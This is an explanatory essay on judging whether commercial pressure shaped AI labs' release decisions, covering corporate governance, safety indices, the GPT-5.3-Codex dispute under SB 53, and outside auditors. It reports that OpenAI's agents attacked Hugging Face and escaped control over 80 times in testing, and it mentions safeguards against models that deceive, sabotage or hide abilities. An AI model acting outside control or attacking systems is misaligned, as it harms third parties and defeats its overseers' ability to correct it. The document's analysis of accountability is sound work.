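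Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does more to protect directors who hold back a model than to force them to hold one back. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission, so a shareholder who sues over a delayed launch would have a weak case. Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the mission, and Delaware law requires them to hold at least 2% of a private company's shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, which is about 24,100 shares at $83 each. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to sue its directors for being too careless, though judges give directors wide latitude in balancing their duties.

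### Who can say no at OpenAI

OpenAI's main company has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of its directors and can remove them. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors are allowed to balance the two.

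The Foundation's safety and security committee can also halt a release, even one that OpenAI's framework would permit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and does not sit on the company's board. This is closer to what M needs, because the committee can stop a launch without sacking anyone. OpenAI left it to Jain to explain the GPT-6.1 decision. If the safety team made that decision before the committee had to, that is better, but outsiders still don't know whether the committee would overrule a chief executive who wanted to launch.

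OpenAI's non-profit board has tried once to use its strongest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The dismissal had put at risk a deal in which employees were about to sell some of their shares. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but standing by its decision would have left the company with almost no staff.

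OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Once it is listed, its staff will be able to see every day how much a delayed model lowers the value of their shares. Before then, the Foundation could publish how often its committee has asked for a delay and whether it got one.

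## How to tell whether commercial pressure changed a decision

Commercial pressure changed a decision if the developer would have chosen differently without it. Nobody can rerun the decision to check, and companies rarely admit it, but outsiders can look for evidence by comparing dates, reading old and new versions of a company's rules, and checking what other developers did with similar models.

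### Five questions to ask

| Question | Where to look | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer set the launch date before it had the test results? | Invitations, partners' launch plans, dates of tests in the system card | The date could have moved, or a government review fixed it |
| Did a requirement change after customers objected, and does its replacement protect as well? | Old and new versions of the terms, safety framework and system card | Better classifiers made the old requirement unnecessary |
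| Does a restriction follow risk or ability to pay? | Price lists, usage limits, rules for vetted access | The developer was short of computing capacity |
| What did comparable developers decide on similar evidence? | Their system cards, outside evaluators' reports | The models differed, or a government asked one company to wait |
| Who could have refused, and is there a record? | Company charter, safety framework, board minutes, court filings | Nobody refused because nothing was wrong |

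If an innocent explanation is true, it usually has consequences that an outsider can check. If better classifiers justified dropping a rule, the developer must already have had them that day, and they should catch as many harmful requests as before. If a shortage of computers explains the limits on a model, they should apply to harmless features as well as dangerous ones, and they should ease when a new data centre opens. If a government asked for a restriction, the restriction should end when the request does. GPT-5.6 passes that last test, because OpenAI opened it to the public as soon as the administration lifted its limits.

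Most companies set launch dates in advance, so a preset date is weak evidence of commercial pressure unless the company couldn't move it. Signs that the date could move include a written plan for bad safety results and earlier launches that the company postponed.

If a rival makes the same decision as a developer, that doesn't rule out commercial pressure, because both may be under it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from outside experts, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own near a dangerous threshold. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do, which is direct evidence that competition shapes the rules, but not that fear of losing sales does.

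The same experts want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. When nobody has the power to refuse a release, you can't tell from the lack of a refusal whether commercial pressure changed the decision.

The most useful evidence would be a record of an objection that somebody overruled. Companies seldom publish such records, but a lawsuit can force them to hand them over. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who attempted suicide after conversations with GPT-4o. If the case reaches discovery, his lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal records of how it tested that model.

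### How much a clue is worth

A clue counts for more when it would be rare in a decision that money hadn't changed. Suppose you start out 30% sure that pressure changed a decision, then learn that the developer loosened a rule after customers complained. Perhaps 90% of developers that gave in to pressure would have done that, but so would 60% of the others, because safeguards improve anyway. By Bayes' rule, you should now be

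(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39% sure.

Suppose instead that you find an email telling testers to finish by Friday no matter what they find. If 20% of decisions changed by pressure produce such an email, and 1% of other decisions do, you should be 90% sure that pressure changed this one. All these percentages are invented, but the difference between the two clues is realistic. If the email could only be in files you aren't allowed to see, failing to find it should leave your estimate at 30%.

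In the table below, "strong" means a clue like the email, and "weak" means one like the loosened rule. "Absent" means there is no public evidence of commercial pressure, either because there was no pressure or because the evidence is private.

| | GPT-4o's one-week safety review | Anthropic's temporary waiver of its data-storage rule | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date set before results | Strong | Weak | Absent |
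| Requirement changed after objections | Absent | Strong | Weak |
| Restriction follows payment | Absent | Weak | Absent |
| Comparable developers | Absent | Weak | Absent |
| Power to refuse | Weak | Absent | Absent |

The launch date clearly shaped the review of GPT-4o, since even a tester who defended the work said the time was squeezed. A longer review might still have reached the same answer. The evidence on who could refuse the launch is weak because it comes from anonymous staff, with no minutes or written objection to support it.

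Anthropic's waiver gets its strong grade because it began twelve weeks before the replacement was available, so better technology can't explain why Anthropic dropped the rule. The other clues are weaker. The waiver came on the same day as Fable 5.1, but companies often make announcements together. It favoured established organisations, which may be safer customers as well as bigger ones. OpenAI had just decided to keep offering zero retention, which could mean either that Anthropic's rule was stricter than necessary or that Anthropic feared losing customers.

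The GPT-6.1 case is a useful comparison because the developer put the results ahead of the planned date. Its one weak grade concerns the successor, GPT-6.2, whose honesty outsiders can't compare with the shelved model's.

### What studies across companies have found

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies made in 2023. OpenAI did best with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on securing their models against theft.

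The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that guarded its models well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero. The scores therefore depend on both whether a company kept its promises and whether it published proof. They also don't show why a company fell short, so an outsider can't tell whether it broke a promise to save money or forgot about it.

In the Future of Life Institute's broader index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

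eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic had the highest average score, 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Anthropic received a C+, but a B- starts at 2.7, so it would have received a B- if just one of the seven reviewers had scored it 0.3 points higher overall. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, which failed, is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's judgment.

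Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can check how far they disagreed. The confidentiality matters more than usual because one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation and helped to draft SB 53. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI, which was in a legal fight with Elon Musk, said it wanted to know whether he was backing its critics. Revanur's grades may have been fair, but publishing them would let readers judge.

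Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download. The objection is partly right, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, as the reviewers asked.

The cut-off date is now a serious limitation because it came six days before Fable 5 launched and several weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has since acted on one of the recommendations by testing its most capable models before staff can use them widely.

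Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, went further than the policies do when he said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's competitor clause, for instance, still requires the company to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that work on responsible AI isn't keeping pace with deployment. That could be because companies put sales first, or because safety research is harder than selling. To find out which, someone would have to collect a few dozen release decisions, good and bad, and ask the same five questions about each. Cases reported in the press are a poor sample because people leak decisions they are angry about.

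### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has banned misleading statements about whether they are following it. The first public accusation that a developer had broken the law came within weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the release as the first that the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model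 without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests hadn't found that ability, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and called the wording of its own framework ambiguous.

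Calvin, whose group helped write the law, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. I would have expected the Midas Project's point to be harder to answer: even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI instead explained its reading in the safety report that came out with the model.

 That is the worst time to do it, because the company is then interpreting a rule while a finished product waits on the answer.

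OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the narrower reading, since the model was part of its effort to regain the lead in AI programming. But a motive doesn't prove that commercial pressure changed the decision, and the public evidence that it did is weak. OpenAI may have always read the rule this way, and an internal document from before GPT-5.3-Codex existed could show whether it had.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that a model "clearly has long-range autonomy". That was a fair question about the models in the attack, which reportedly worked on their own for days, but their autonomy doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same five months earlier.

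The original complaint has led to no publicly known action. In February, the California attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His two claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, so the court may never rule on whether the February release broke SB 53.

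Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Incidents at other labs weaken the claim that OpenAI's culture was unusual, but they don't show that its testing was safe enough.

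The state will need internal records to prove the part about growth, and it says OpenAI hasn't handed them over. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The incidents were of many kinds, and not all of them were cyberattacks.

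The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, or about half an hour of sales at the invented $130 million a week used earlier. The state's other requests could cost far more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders that could change how the company tests its models.

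### Evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Some outsiders have already had this kind of access for particular reviews. METR read an unredacted risk report at Anthropic, and in the autumn METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's safeguards.

Those reviews dealt with technical evidence, which helps show whether a new safeguard protects as well as the old one. An evaluator who sees only test results can't tell whether the sales team had already promised a customer the model. Evaluators would also need the launch calendar, customers' requests for exceptions and any objections that managers overruled. They should be able to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. METR didn't have that freedom when it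 tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside auditors are further behind, since the companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of the year to hire them. Their contracts will largely determine what they are allowed to read, so an outsider should ask to see the terms before giving much weight to a clean report.

Auditors routinely check minutes and signatures, so they are well suited to finding out who could have refused a release. An audit of controls can confirm that the right person signed, but it may not show that the model was safe or that the person felt free to refuse. Audits required by law, as in Illinois, are harder for a company to drop than audits it promised voluntarily.

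Employees often know things that evaluators and auditors won't find in a file, such as a warning given in a meeting. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected those who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally.

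The law probably doesn't cover a salesperson who knows that a contract fixed the launch date, because assessing safety risks isn't part of the job. It also doesn't protect staff who go to a newspaper, even though that is how the public learned about GPT-4o's review. And it may not protect an employee who reports a rushed review, because the review may break no law and pose no catastrophic danger that the employee could point to.

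Written rules may also do little if staff expect trouble for speaking up. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. At OpenAI, Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the 2025 subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", The Decoder reports. A junior tester who wants to delay a launch has more to lose than a senior employee objecting to a legal tactic.
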